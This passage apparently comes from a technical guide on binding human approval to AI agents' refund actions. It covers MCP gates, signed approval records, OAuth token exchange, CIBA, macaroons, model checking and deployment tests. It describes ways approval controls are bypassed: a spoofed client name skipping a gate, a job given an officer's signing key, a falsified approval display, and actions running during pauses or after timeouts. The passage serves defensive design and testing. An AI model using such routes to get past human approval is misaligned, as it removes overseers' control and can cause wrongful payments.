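The rule assumes that any call with the internal client's name has already been through the dialog, but the client fills in that name itself. Model Context Protocol's *RequestMeta*, a page about the PHP developer kit, says that sending client information is only a SHOULD, and that a server MUST NOT refuse a request without it. A missing name does no harm here, because it doesn't match and the gate requires approval as usual. But if an outside program could reach the server and used the internal client's name, step 5 would run the tool without steps 1 to 3 having happened.

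This risk may be acceptable on a developer's own machine if the server can't be reached from outside. Spring AI Community describes no check in this gate beyond the name comparison, so anyone who opens the server to other programs should test it with a copied name. The rule could also fail without an attacker, for example if a later version of the playground ran scheduled jobs through the same internal client. Their calls would match the name, but nobody would have seen a dialog.

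A secret that the playground creates at start-up and shares only with its chat program would be better evidence than a name, because an outside program couldn't copy it from the documentation. But it would prove only where the call came from, and the server needs evidence that somebody approved this particular call before it can safely skip the second question.

The retailer can avoid the problem by asking for approval only at the last gate. The accounts harness would drop its own prompt for large refunds and show the user that the request is waiting for finance. The support harness can keep the clerk's prompt, since the clerk is answering a different question, whether the agent has understood the customer's request.

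### A decision for each refund path

The ledger is the best place for the retailer's gate, if the company can change it. A large refund would first go onto a list of requests that the bank doesn't read. A finance officer would log in to an approval page, see the order, the amount and the reason, and approve or refuse. If the officer approved, the ledger would immediately create the refund entry.

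If the company can't change the ledger, the refund server can keep the list, and the analysts' database login has to become read-only. Refunds that employees type in by hand would then need a separate control.

| Path | On the caller's side | Who decides on a large refund | Until somebody decides | If the ledger can't be changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The harness shows that the request is waiting | Finance officer, on the approval page | No refund entry | Gate in the refund server |
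| Support | The clerk confirms the request, which doesn't count as approval | Finance officer, on the approval page | No refund entry, and the clerk can tell the customer about the delay | Gate in the refund server |
| Nightly | The job files the request at 23:00 and carries on with small refunds | Finance officer, the next morning | No refund entry, and the request stays on the list | Gate in the refund server |
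| Partner | The support agent reports the task as still in progress and doesn't ask the partner to authorise it | Finance officer, on the approval page | No refund entry, and the partner's task stays open | Gate in the refund server |
| Database | Analysts can read the ledger, and changes to refunds become requests | Finance officer, on the approval page | The old entry stays as it is | Read-only login, with corrections made through the refund server |

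## Bind the approval to the exact action and carry it onward

If the approval page is part of the ledger, the officer approves a request on the list and the ledger enters that request. But many companies would rather have one approval page for refunds, invoices and payroll. With a shared page, the officer's decision reaches the ledger as a message from another program, possibly through the refund server and a harness. The ledger then has to check that the message is genuine and that it concerns this exact refund.

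### Why a login is not an approval

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, a short article from 1988, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler collected statistics in a file in a directory called SYSX, so the company gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Then:

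1. A user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, and opened it.
4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing information.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the company and the user, and had no way to tell the operating system whose authority it was using. The code was correct until the company gave the compiler the extra permission.

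On the partner path, the support harness is the deputy. Its login allows it to enter refunds because clerks need to do so. When the partner's agent requests €800 for order 4826, the harness uses the same login, so the refund server identifies it as a caller that may issue refunds. The finance department needs evidence about this particular refund, which the login doesn't provide.

An access token has the same weakness. It is a credential that a program presents instead of a password, usually with a time limit and a scope such as `refunds:write`. If a finance officer logs in to a harness at 09:00 and the harness gets a one-hour token with that scope, the token authorizes every refund until 10:00, regardless of the order or amount.

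Hardy considered making the compiler check file names, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and some users might have good reason to write there. Hardy preferred a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and presumably didn't have one. An approval that names the order and the amount works similarly, since nobody can apply it to a different refund. But a program can normally use a capability many times, while the retailer's policy allows one refund per approval.

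### From a request to a signed record

Suppose a clerk's agent requests €620 for order 4841. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the action. The ledger writes the request in a canonical form, in which the same refund always produces exactly the same text.
2. Show it. The approval page displays the values from that text to a finance officer, instead of a summary written by the agent.
3. Sign it. If the officer approves, the page adds the approver, the program that may use the approval (the audience), an expiry time and a one-time number. It then signs everything with a key that no other program holds.
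4. Compare it and use it up. Just before entering the refund, the ledger compares the signed action with the one it is about to perform, and marks the number as used.

The canonical form matters because `"amount": 620`, `"amount": 620.00` and `"amount_cents": 62000` can all mean the same refund, but a signature for one doesn't fit the others. RFC 8785, one of the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish standards and proposals, fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the format of numbers. It doesn't convert euros into cents, so the retailer still has to choose its fields. They could be:

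```
{"action":"refund","amount_cents":62000,"currency":"EUR",
 "order":"4841","pay_to":"card-7","request":"r-311"}
```

(The real text would be on one line.) Two of these fields go beyond the retailer's policy. `pay_to` identifies the card or account that gets the money. The policy mentions only the order and the amount, so somebody who changed the customer's account details after the approval could redirect the refund without breaking the policy. `request` stays the same when a harness retries, so a ledger that accepts each request number only once would have prevented the double payment in the earlier timeout example.

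The retailer also has an Austrian branch with its own ledger, which accepts approvals from the same page. The officer approves the refund at 14:00 for the German ledger, and the page issues this record:

```
{"type": "retailer/refund-approval/v1",
 "action": { ... the six fields above ... },
 "approver": "officer-3",
 "audience": "ledger-de",
 "expires": "2026-12-01T14:10:00+01:00",
 "number": "n-90417",
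 "signature": "..."}
```

The German ledger then runs a check like this one:

```
def enter_refund(action, approval):
    require(signature_is_valid(approval, APPROVAL_PAGE_KEY))
    require(approval.type == "retailer/refund-approval/v1")
    require(approval.audience == "ledger-de")
    require(now() < approval.expires)
    require(is_finance_officer(approval.approver))
    require(canonical(approval.action) == canonical(action))
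    with single_step():
        require(unused(approval.number) and unused(action.request))
        mark_used(approval.number, action.request)
        write_refund(action)
```

| Time | Attempt with this approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | €6,200 for order 4841 in the German ledger | Refused, because the signed amount is €620 |
| 14:03 | €620 for order 4841 in the Austrian ledger | Refused, because the audience is `ledger-de` |
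| 14:04 | €620 for order 4841 in the German ledger | Entered, and the number is now used |
| 14:05 | The same call again | Refused, because the number is used |

If the agent had also changed the amount in the approval to €6,200, the signature would no longer have matched. If its first correct call had come at 14:11, the ledger would have rejected it as expired.

Each ledger keeps its own list of used numbers, so the one-time number doesn't stop the same approval from being used at two ledgers. The audience field prevents this, but it is easy to leave out because the one-time number seems to cover the same risk. Without the audience check, the Austrian ledger would have accepted the approval at 14:03 and the German one a minute later, and the company would have paid €1,240 on an approval for €620.

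The last three lines have to succeed or fail together. If the ledger marked the number and then crashed, the customer would get nothing, and if it wrote the refund first and then crashed, a retry could pay twice. The ledger can delete approval numbers some time after they expire, since the time check rejects them. It has to keep request numbers longer, because an officer could approve the same request again.

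The ten minutes start when the officer approves, so the officer can take all night to decide. Ten minutes is also well within the policy's one-hour limit. The retailer should sign approvals with a key pair rather than an HMAC. To check an HMAC, the ledger needs the same secret key that produced it, so the ledger could forge approvals. With a key pair, the ledger and any auditor can check approvals but can't create them.

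### The same rule in European payments law

Banks faced this problem before agents existed. Malicious software in a customer's browser could wait until the customer approved a €50 transfer, then change the amount and recipient before the request reached the bank. If the approval code showed only that the customer was present, the bank would still have accepted the altered transfer.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, therefore requires a link between the customer's authentication and a specific amount and payee when the customer pays remotely. The detailed rules are in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 and have applied since September 2019:

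- The payment provider makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The provider accepts the code only for that amount and payee.
- Any change to either one invalidates the code.

The regulation also requires providers to accept each code only once and to protect the displayed amount and payee from tampering. This is nearly the same as the retailer's procedure, except that it uses the payee instead of the order.

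The rule has exemptions, such as for small payments and some corporate payment systems. When a payer approves a batch, the code is specific to the total and the payees. By that wording, swapping two customers' refunds of €620 and €450 within a batch wouldn't invalidate the code. The rule also wouldn't have caught the analyst's €9,000 edit, because the total the bank received already included it. The retailer therefore needs its own approval for each large refund, even if its bank follows the law.

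### Token exchange records who acts for whom

On the partner path, a request passes from the partner's agent to the support harness, then to the refund server and the ledger. Companies that want to carry authority along such a chain usually start with OAuth 2.0, a framework in which an authorisation server issues access tokens that other servers accept.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), standardised a way for a server to trade a token it has received for a new one that suits the next server. The new token can work in either of two ways. With impersonation, the server that presents it is indistinguishable from the original party. With delegation, the server keeps its own identity, and the token names both. After two exchanges with delegation, the refund server could present this token to the ledger:

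```
{"aud": "ledger-de",
 "sub": "complaints-agent.partner.example",
 "act": {"sub": "refund-server",
         "act": {"sub": "support-harness"}}}
```

The outer `act` names the current actor, and the nested `act` names an earlier one. The partner's agent is still the subject, so the ledger can record whom the refund server is acting for. This improves on the earlier arrangement, in which the support harness's login hid the partner.

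The earlier actors, however, are recorded only as history. The standard forbids the ledger from using them in access decisions, so a rule such as "refuse if the support harness was involved" would violate it. The finance officer isn't in the chain because even a complete chain shows only who passed the request on, and the officer didn't act for the partner.

Exchanging a token that did contain the officer's approval could remove the approval's limits. Jones and colleagues describe an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the approval expires at 14:10, the authorisation server could exchange it at 14:09 for a token that lasts an hour. The exchange also doesn't invalidate the old token unless that type of token is single-use, so a harness could exchange one approval twice and get two valid tokens.

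*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six profiles for preserving and validating the chain, which differ partly in how much of it they disclose. The June draft expires on 17 December 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent delegation relationships. Its April draft expired on 1 November. A better chain would help an auditor trace how the €800 request reached the ledger, but it would contain an approval only if somebody added one.

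### Detailed requests carry the amount

An ordinary OAuth scope can express "may issue refunds" but not "may issue this refund". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), added a field called `authorization_details` for this purpose. One of their examples is permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant. For order 4841, the field could contain:

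```
[{"type": "retailer_refund",
  "actions": ["enter"],
  "locations": ["https://ledger-de.example"],
  "order": "4841",
  "amount_cents": 62000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "pay_to": "card-7"}]
```

The authorisation server asks the user to consent to these details and attaches them to the token, and the ledger enforces them. The authorisation server must refuse a request that contains an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value, or that lacks a required field. A misspelt `amount_cents` therefore can't become permission for an unlimited amount, if the retailer made the field compulsory when it defined the type.

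The details survive a hop only if the next token includes them and the next server can interpret them. It is difficult for an authorisation server to check whether a new request stays within an old permission. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that there is no standard way to compare two requests, because the meaning of the fields depends on the service. A payment of €600 is permitted under a spending limit of €620, but not under an approval for a refund of exactly €620. Whoever defines `retailer_refund` has to specify which comparison applies, and every authorisation server on the path has to implement it.

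If an object lists several actions and several locations, it requests every combination. A developer who put both ledgers under `locations` would be requesting permission to enter the refund in each, which is the mistake the audience field was meant to prevent. The token also remains valid after it is used, until it expires, so the ledger still has to keep a list of used approvals.

The safest option is for the ledger itself to write the details. The Internet Engineering Task Force draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (February 2026) would let a server refuse a call and return the exact details it needs. The agent could then use them in its next request without guessing the format. This would complete the first step of the procedure, fixing the action, in a way that other companies' clients could follow.

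### Approval on a separate device

A detailed request still has to reach the right person. URL-mode elicitation and A2A's auth-required state both send the question back towards whoever made the request, which on the support path is the clerk. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, or CIBA for short, specify another route. It separates the device on which somebody uses a service from the device on which the user logs in and consents. For the retailer, it could work like this:

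1. The refund server asks the company's login provider for approval from a named finance officer.
2. The provider contacts the officer's phone.
3. The officer logs in there and agrees or refuses.
4. If the officer agrees, the refund server gets a token.

Nothing passes through the clerk's harness. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes the standard, says CIBA is for cases where the program has to start the process and the user needn't do anything on the device where the service runs. It can therefore also be used for a headless run, but an officer who is asleep at 23:00 won't answer.

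Ubisecure's *OpenID Connect CIBA authentication method Developer Guide* describes CIBA's `binding_message` field as readable text for both devices to display, so that the user can match them. The field is optional in Ubisecure's product, but ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, requires it in one of its profiles.

The field does less than its name suggests. The client writes the message, which doesn't by itself limit what the client may do with the token. A faulty refund server could send "Refund EUR 62.00, order 4841" and then use the token to refund €620. Comparing the two screens won't expose this if the clerk has one and the officer has the other.

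The remedy is to combine the two standards. RFC 9396 allows `authorization_details` in CIBA requests, and the login provider can use those details to generate the text shown on the officer's phone. The officer then approves the same amount that goes into the token. When a server later exchanges the token, the same losses can occur as with any other token.

### Macaroons keep every condition

OAuth relies on each authorisation server to keep a permission from growing. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a credential for cloud services with this limit built in. A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions, called caveats. Any holder can add a caveat, but nobody can remove one.

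Suppose the ledger creates a macaroon for the refund on order 4841, using a secret key K. It computes a chain of HMACs, in which each result becomes the key for the next:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 58")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order = 4841")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount_cents = 62000")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < 14:10")
```

The macaroon contains its name, the three caveats and s3. An agent can pass on a weaker version by using s3 as the key for a fourth caveat, such as "only from this address". To remove the time limit, it would need s2, which it can't work out from s3. When a request arrives, the ledger recomputes the chain from K and checks that every caveat is true.

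A third-party caveat requires proof from another service, which can be the approval page:

1. The ledger adds the caveat "a finance officer has approved request r-311" and creates a fresh key for it. It encrypts this key twice, once for the approval page and once for itself.
2. The agent takes the first encrypted copy to the approval page.
3. The page decrypts it and asks an officer. If the officer agrees, the page returns a second macaroon, called a discharge, which it signs with the fresh key. The page can add caveats of its own, such as an earlier expiry.
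4. The agent binds the discharge to the original macaroon, for example by hashing their two signatures together, and sends both to the ledger.
5. The ledger decrypts its own copy of the fresh key and checks everything.

Step 4 binds the discharge so that it works only with the original macaroon. Otherwise, if an agent mistakenly sent its request to the wrong server, that server could steal the discharge and use it to satisfy the same caveat in its own macaroon.

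Caveats also fail closed. In Birgisson and colleagues' verification procedure, the server accepts a caveat only after establishing that it is true, so a ledger that doesn't understand a condition refuses the request. Claude Code's approval flag for MCP tools, by contrast, fails open.

But the ledger should add the third-party caveat itself, because whoever adds it also chooses who has to give the proof. If the ledger handed out a macaroon without the caveat and left the refund server to add it, nothing would force the server to do so. The ledger also needs its list of used numbers, because verification doesn't record earlier uses and would accept the same macaroon and discharge again until 14:10.

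The main drawback is that checking a macaroon requires K, which only the service that created it has, so an auditor or a gateway can't verify the approval independently. The designers outline a public-key version without this limit. Madden (2024), in slides on macaroons, notes that they can carry familiar OAuth fields such as audience and expiry as caveats, but lists the lack of a standard as one reason not to use them. A retailer that controls both the ledger and the approval page could manage without a standard, but it could hardly expect the partner to do so.

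| Method | What survives a hop | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | The party the request is for, and the current actor | Use of earlier actors in decisions, the original expiry, single use |
| Detailed authorisation requests | Order, amount and recipient, if the next token includes them | A common rule for what counts as the same permission or a smaller one |
| CIBA | The token that the login provider issues | The text the officer saw, unless the token contains the same details |
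| Macaroons | Every caveat, including the demand for an approval | Nothing from the list, but only the creator can check it, and single use needs a separate record |

The retailer's signed record can travel with any of these as an ordinary field in the call. The programs in between don't need to understand it, and if one of them changes it, the ledger's check fails. Someone who steals the record gains little, because it permits only the refund the officer approved, to the account the officer saw.

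### AP2, AAuth and CHAP

Three newer proposals deal with agents directly, though none of them is an established standard.

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies. AP2 uses signed records, called mandates, for purchases. In the first version, a buyer who is present signs a cart mandate that lists the exact items and price. A buyer who wants the agent to shop alone signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. A payment mandate then shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved.

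A cart mandate is like the retailer's approval record, while an intent mandate is like permission for the nightly job to refund anything up to a limit. That permission may be sensible for small refunds, but above €500 it would break the policy, because the officer would have approved a range instead of one order and one amount.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives every agent its own signing key. The agent signs each request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. A "person server" represents the agent's user and can decide on individual actions. It can also approve a mission, a plain-language description of what the agent intends to do, and a hash fixes the approved text. The user can question the agent before consenting. The document is an individual's draft without a working group, and its June version expires on 19 December 2026.

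The hash ensures that nobody changes the mission after its approval, but it doesn't determine which actions the mission covers. If the text is "Refund the parcels that came back damaged this week", someone still has to judge whether that includes a €620 refund for order 4841. The draft lets either a human or an AI make that judgment. On the partner path, the person server would presumably represent someone at the partner, so the retailer would have to require its own officer's approval separately, perhaps through the access server that AAuth lets a resource owner run.

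*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) focuses more on the record of human review. The protocol keeps a log to which programs can only add entries. It can record an approval as a signed decision, and a reviewer's edit as a structured list of changes with a reason. In the paper's opening example, which would fit the retailer's support team, an agent proposes a credit above a threshold and a reviewer changes the amount. The new amount exceeds a second threshold, so another reviewer has to take part before a different agent issues the credit.

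Binding matters in that case because the amount changed during the review. If the credit rises from €620 to €700, an approval for €620 must not count for the new amount, and the second reviewer has to approve the edited version. An auditor could use CHAP's log to see which version each person approved. But to prevent a wrong payment, the program that issues the credit has to check the approval first.

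CHAP is a public draft, version 0.2 from June 2026, with working implementations in TypeScript and Python. Shahid and colleagues at Brightbeam AI consider it stable enough for experiments and early pilots, but advise anyone who needs stability guarantees to wait for version 1.0. Signatures are optional, so a company that wants signed approvals should check that its installation includes them.

### Name the protocol in every signed record

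The approval page may use one key for refunds, invoices and perhaps AP2 mandates. Each use can be secure by itself and still endanger the others. Cortier and Delaune (2008), in *Safely composing security protocols*, show this with two tiny protocols between A and B, where {x} means that A has encrypted x so that only B can read it:

```
protocol 1:   A -> B:  {secret}
protocol 2:   A -> B:  {random number}
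              B -> A:  random number
```

Protocol 1 keeps the secret safe when it runs alone. In protocol 2, B shows that it can decrypt messages by decrypting whatever it receives and sending back the result. An attacker who has copied the encrypted message from protocol 1 can therefore send it to B as if it belonged to protocol 2, and B will return the secret decrypted.

The remedy is to put a label inside the encryption, {1, secret} and {2, random number}. B then rejects the copied message because it has the wrong label. Cortier and Delaune proved that this works in general. If a protocol has a security property when it runs alone, it keeps that property alongside another protocol that shares its keys, provided mainly that:

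- no encrypted, signed or hashed part of one protocol can have the same form as such a part of the other;
- neither protocol sends long-term secret keys as readable content.

Different labels in all such parts are enough to meet the first condition. The theorem covers secrecy and several kinds of authentication against an attacker who can intercept, block and invent messages.

Suppose that at the end of each month, an officer at the retailer confirms that the figures for an order are correct, and the approval page signs only the order number and the amount. Somebody could then present that confirmation to the ledger as approval for a refund. The `type` field in the retailer's record prevents this by labeling what the signature is for, as long as the ledger checks that field.

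The confirmation also needs its own label. That label would not protect the refund protocol if the page had another function that signed any text a caller supplied, because the caller could supply a complete refund approval, label included.

Cortier and Delaune's theorem doesn't cover injective agreement, under which each completed run on one side matches a separate run on the other, because their logic can't count events. The retailer needs something close to this, since each approval must be used only once. Labels prevent a month-end confirmation from being accepted as a refund approval, but the retailer also needs the list of used numbers to prevent the same approval from being used twice.

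### What a signed approval cannot show

The ledger's check would accept the €620 approval even if the officer had pressed the button without reading the page. The signature shows that the approval page recorded a yes to that text, but not that the officer understood it, could have refused, or had any way of knowing whether the parcel arrived broken.

The signature may not show what was on the officer's screen. If the agent's harness draws the approval page, a fault or an attacker could make it show €62 while the officer's device signs €620. This is why European payments law requires the display to be protected. The retailer can reduce the risk by having the page, or a separate phone, generate the display from the canonical text.

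An approval record can pass every line of the check even if no person approved the action. Suppose a developer, tired of stalled refunds, gives the nightly job access to the key that signs for `officer-3`. The job can then produce a record with the right order, amount, audience and expiry. The same happens if the client controls the channel through which the officer answers and a script sends the approval.

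A genuine officer may also lack the authority to approve a particular refund. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether somebody validly granted that authority or who is legally responsible. They have reason to stress this gap because they propose their own legal and technical system to close it, but the retailer can easily run into it. If the finance director had limited `officer-3` to refunds of up to €600, the approval for €620 would still pass the ledger's check, which only tests whether the person is a finance officer.

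The company can add that limit to the check. It can also have the approval page record whether it identified the officer by a password, a phone code or a hardware key that somebody has to touch. The ledger could then require the hardware key for large refunds, so a script with a stolen password couldn't approve them.

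## Test the combined system

In the retailer's design, the ledger checks every large refund, but the real programs may not behave as the design requires. A model checker can search a simplified description of the system for ways around the check. The retailer then has to test the real programs and compare the ledger with the approval records.

### A model of one refund

Model checking examines every state a system can reach, not just the few a tester thinks of. A person first describes the system as a set of variables and the steps that can change them. The checker tries every step from the starting state, then from each new state, until it finds no more states. It tests a rule in each state. If the rule fails, the checker prints the sequence of steps that led there. If it explores short sequences before long ones, no shorter sequence breaks the rule.

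The model here covers one refund, €900 for order 4812. It has three variables, which all start at "no":

- **approved**: a finance officer has approved €900 for this order
- **requested**: the refund server has received a call for this refund
- **entered**: the ledger contains this refund

| Step | Allowed when | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The officer approves | approved = no | approved = yes |
| The accounts harness sends the call | approved = yes, requested = no | requested = yes |
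| The support harness sends the call | requested = no | requested = yes |
| The server enters the refund | requested = yes, entered = no | entered = yes |

The rule is that no refund above €500 may enter the ledger without a matching approval. The model has a single order and amount, so "entered" must never be yes while "approved" is no. A later approval can't hide a violation, because the checker also examines the state before that approval.

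With only the accounts harness connected, there is one possible run: the officer approves, the harness sends the call and the server enters the refund. The rule holds in all four of its states. Once the company connects the support harness, the checker finds a run of two steps that breaks the rule:

1. The support harness sends the call.
2. The server enters the refund.

The company moves the gate into the refund server by adding "approved = yes" to the conditions for entering the refund. The support harness can still send its call, but the refund waits until the officer approves, so the bad state is no longer reachable. It becomes reachable again if the model includes the database tool, which can enter a refund without calling the server.

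| System | Reachable states | States that break the rule | Shortest bad run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts harness only, with its own gate | 4 | 0 | None |
| Support harness added | 6 | 1 | 2 steps |
| Gate moved to the refund server | 5 | 0 | None |
| Database tool added | 8 | 2 | 1 step |
| Gate moved to the ledger | 6 | 0 | None |

The model can't show a double payment, because "entered" is either yes or no. To look for one, the retailer could replace "entered" with a count of refunds, let the server accept a new call after each entry, and require that refunds never outnumber approvals. Even with the gate in the refund server and no database tool, the checker would then find a five-step run that ends with the company paying €1,800 on one approval: approve, send, enter, send again, enter again.

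A checker can also test whether the officer could have refused, which no single run can show. It examines every state of the model, so it can confirm that the officer can also refuse in every state where the officer can approve.

### What can go wrong with a model

Each yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations, so thirty variables have more than a billion. *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification* (2026) describes this "state space explosion" as the most notorious difficulty of the method. The retailer should therefore model only what affects the approval and leave out details such as the wording of a complaint.

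A model can also pass because somebody wrote the rule wrongly. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a good precaution. For each rule, the developers also wrote a deliberately broken model that permits the forbidden step, and their test suite fails if the checker doesn't catch it. Their main rule resembles the retailer's. It forbids any action without a matching, unexpired token from an "allow" decision, and it held in all 291 reachable states of the intact model. The same test for the refund model is to remove the gate from the server, which should bring back the two-step run.

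The same developers replay recorded runs of the real system through the model. If the model rejects a run, their automated build fails and somebody has to correct the model or the code.

Results also depend on assumptions about people. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) used a proof tool to verify that a gateway performs an action only if the human approved exactly that action. The proof assumed that the human decides from the trusted fields on the approval card, not from the agent's explanation, and that the agent cannot enrol before the human does. The tool found counterexamples when either assumption was removed. The retailer should therefore also test who can register a device or key as `officer-3`. The guarantee that each approval works at most once needed neither assumption.

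### AgentRFC: five protocols and eleven principles

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, March 2026) applied model checking to the agent protocols themselves, testing MCP, A2A and three others against eleven principles. One principle is that sensitive operations need the user's explicit consent, and another is that an agent can't delegate more authority than it has. The last is composition safety, which requires that security properties still hold when protocols are connected.

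Their method has four stages:

1. Extract the rules from each specification and record whether each is a MUST, a SHOULD or a MAY. For MCP they found 37 rules in eight documents.
2. Turn the rules into a model in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps. Steps by an attacker stay separate from normal steps.
3. Have a checker called TLC test each principle separately, since it would otherwise stop at the first failure.
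4. Replay the bad runs as tests on real software.

Zheng and Zhang count 33 violations in the specifications. Their 42 tests on developer kits and official example servers confirmed violations in live software. Five further models each combined two protocols, or two systems using the same protocol. Of the 21 rules for these combinations, 20 failed, and analysing one protocol alone could not have detected any of those failures.

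One of the combined models resembles the retailer's partner path. In that model, an operation that needs consent under one protocol happens without consent because it goes through another protocol that has no consent step.

The word "violation" covers several kinds of finding here, which Zheng and Zhang label separately:

| Source of the requirement | Their example | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
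| A MUST in the specification | MCP servers must sanitise tool outputs | The software breaks the specification |
| A SHOULD in the specification | MCP clients should obtain consent | The software ignores a recommendation |
| Only the researchers' principles | A2A has no rule on consent | The design falls short of the researchers' standard |
| Their picture of a complete protocol | ANP, one of the other three, barely defines its message format | The protocol leaves something undefined |

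Only a failure in the top row is a reportable breach. A harness that sends the €900 refund without a prompt fails the consent principle but doesn't break a MUST in MCP, so the retailer can't expect a protocol's maintainers to treat the missing approval as a bug.

The same caution applies to the 20 failures out of 21. The researchers wrote the rules for combinations themselves, and neither protocol says how a program connecting the two must behave. A model that permits whatever the specifications don't forbid is likely to contain a bad run. The result is good evidence that the specifications don't guarantee safe combinations, but it doesn't measure how many real deployments are unsafe.

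The models are also small, with two or three agents and two capabilities. A bad run found in one is a real run of that model, but finding none doesn't rule out a problem with more agents. The specifications have changed since. One principle requires credentials to end when a session closes, but MCP has had no sessions since July, so that check would need rewriting. Zheng and Zhang withheld the full runs until they had finished reporting the problems to the developers, and promised a complete version.

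A fuller study followed in June, though it isn't labeled as the full version of the earlier one. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 35 findings at specification level, 12 of which their tests also confirmed in software. They ran 80 tests and built eight combined models, in which 30 of 43 security requirements failed. The list of requirements changed between the two studies, so this result doesn't mean that the protocols improved after March. Twelve of the 43 requirements are controls that check whether a connecting program adds authority or hides records when it has no right to.

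For MCP combined with A2A, seven of nine requirements failed. Zheng and colleagues also checked who was responsible for each protection and found that no protocol makes anyone responsible for the program in the middle. On the partner path, that program is the support harness. Their study combined only two systems at a time, explored at most 12 operations, and used an MCP developer kit from before the July revision.

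### Seven tests for a real deployment

The retailer should run its tests on a copy of the system that doesn't send payments to the bank. In each test, somebody requests a €900 refund on a test order and then checks the ledger, since a harness can report a refusal even when the refund went through.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Client without prompts | Calls the refund tool from a client that can't show questions | The request appears on the officer's list, and the ledger has no refund |
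| Headless run | Gives the nightly job one large refund among several small ones | The job files the large request, enters the small refunds and finishes |
| Timeout | Leaves one request unanswered, and delivers another's approval after it has expired | No refund in either case |
| Retry | Cuts the connection after the ledger enters an approved refund but before the reply arrives | The harness sends the call again, and the ledger still has one refund |
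| Restart | Restarts the refund server and the approval page while a request is waiting | The request is still on the list, or the caller gets an error and has to start again |
| Older protocol version | Connects with the MCP revision from November 2025 | The same list and the same gate, or a refused connection |
| New client | Connects a client that nobody has configured for approvals | The same list and the same gate, or a refused login |

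A ledger that rejected every refund would pass most of these tests. For each client, the tester therefore needs one request that the officer approves, which should produce exactly one refund, and one that the officer refuses, which should produce none. The system should issue a refund of €450 without asking the officer. The tester can also switch off the gate in the test copy to confirm that the tests then fail. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists tests that cannot fail as one of six common causes of faults in harnesses.

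**Clients without prompts.** A tester can imitate a client that can't prompt its user by removing elicitation from the supported features listed in each MCP request. If the server sends an elicitation request anyway, and the client uses the official Python kit but has no way to answer, the kit returns an error and the call fails, according to Model Context Protocol's guide to the kit. This result is also acceptable for a company that relies on elicitation.

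Joshi argues that a headless run, meaning one with nobody present, should immediately refuse anything that needs a person's answer and report that nobody was there. The harness has to decide for each run whether anyone is present. If it marks a whole chat as attended because someone typed in it once, a job that starts there hours later may inherit that person's authority. The tester should therefore run the nightly job twice, once from a fresh start and once in a chat that an officer has just used. Even a harness's own developer can overlook such cases. When Joshi applied a 30-item checklist to a self-built harness, 11 items held, 14 didn't, and five remained untested.

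**Timeouts and retries.** An action can still happen after the software reports a timeout. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, observed this in three of six agent frameworks, so the tester should check the ledger again some minutes later. Khan also found that LangGraph and its JavaScript version ran an action twice when it was placed before the approval question, because the framework repeated the whole step after the answer. The tester should check that both calls carry the same request number, which the ledger needs to detect the repeat.

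**Restarts.** Unless the developers supply their own key, the Python kit protects a pending question with one it creates when the server starts. After a restart, the server therefore rejects the old `requestState` and the client has to start again. The same happens if the answer reaches another copy of the server, so the tester should run at least two copies. No money leaves in either case, but somebody has to answer the question again. Joshi describes a less obvious fault, in which a program shutting down answers its open questions with "cancel" and the agent mistakes this for a person's refusal.

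The kit also gives the client the same error message for an expired question, a changed amount and a lost key. If a tester changes €900 to €9,000 and gets a rejection, it may only be because the question expired, which happens after ten minutes by default. The reason is recorded in the server's log.

**Older protocol versions.** According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, a client built with the current TypeScript kit still opens connections with a 2025 version of the protocol by default. The kit's standard web server accepts these connections unless the developers set `legacy: 'reject'`. A client set to choose the version automatically falls back to the older one without an error, so the tester should use the kit to check which version the connection used.

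In the Python kit, if a server sends the new kind of question over an old connection, an error stops the refund. The danger is that a developer may get rid of the error by adding separate code for old clients that leaves out the question.

**New clients.** A company can also run MCP's conformance tests on its deployed programs. Carleton (2026) presented a hosted version of the tests for this purpose in September. A client that passes the conformance tests still needs the test in the table.

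### Two actions in the same step

Another test covers agents that do several things at once. Five of the six frameworks in Khan's study can request approval before an action. In all five, the request paused only its own branch of the work, while an action in a parallel branch went ahead, so a later refusal came too late to stop it.

Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions the pause holds back:

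| Position of the action | Happened during the pause |
|---|---|
| Same step as the question, in a parallel branch | 577 of 577 |
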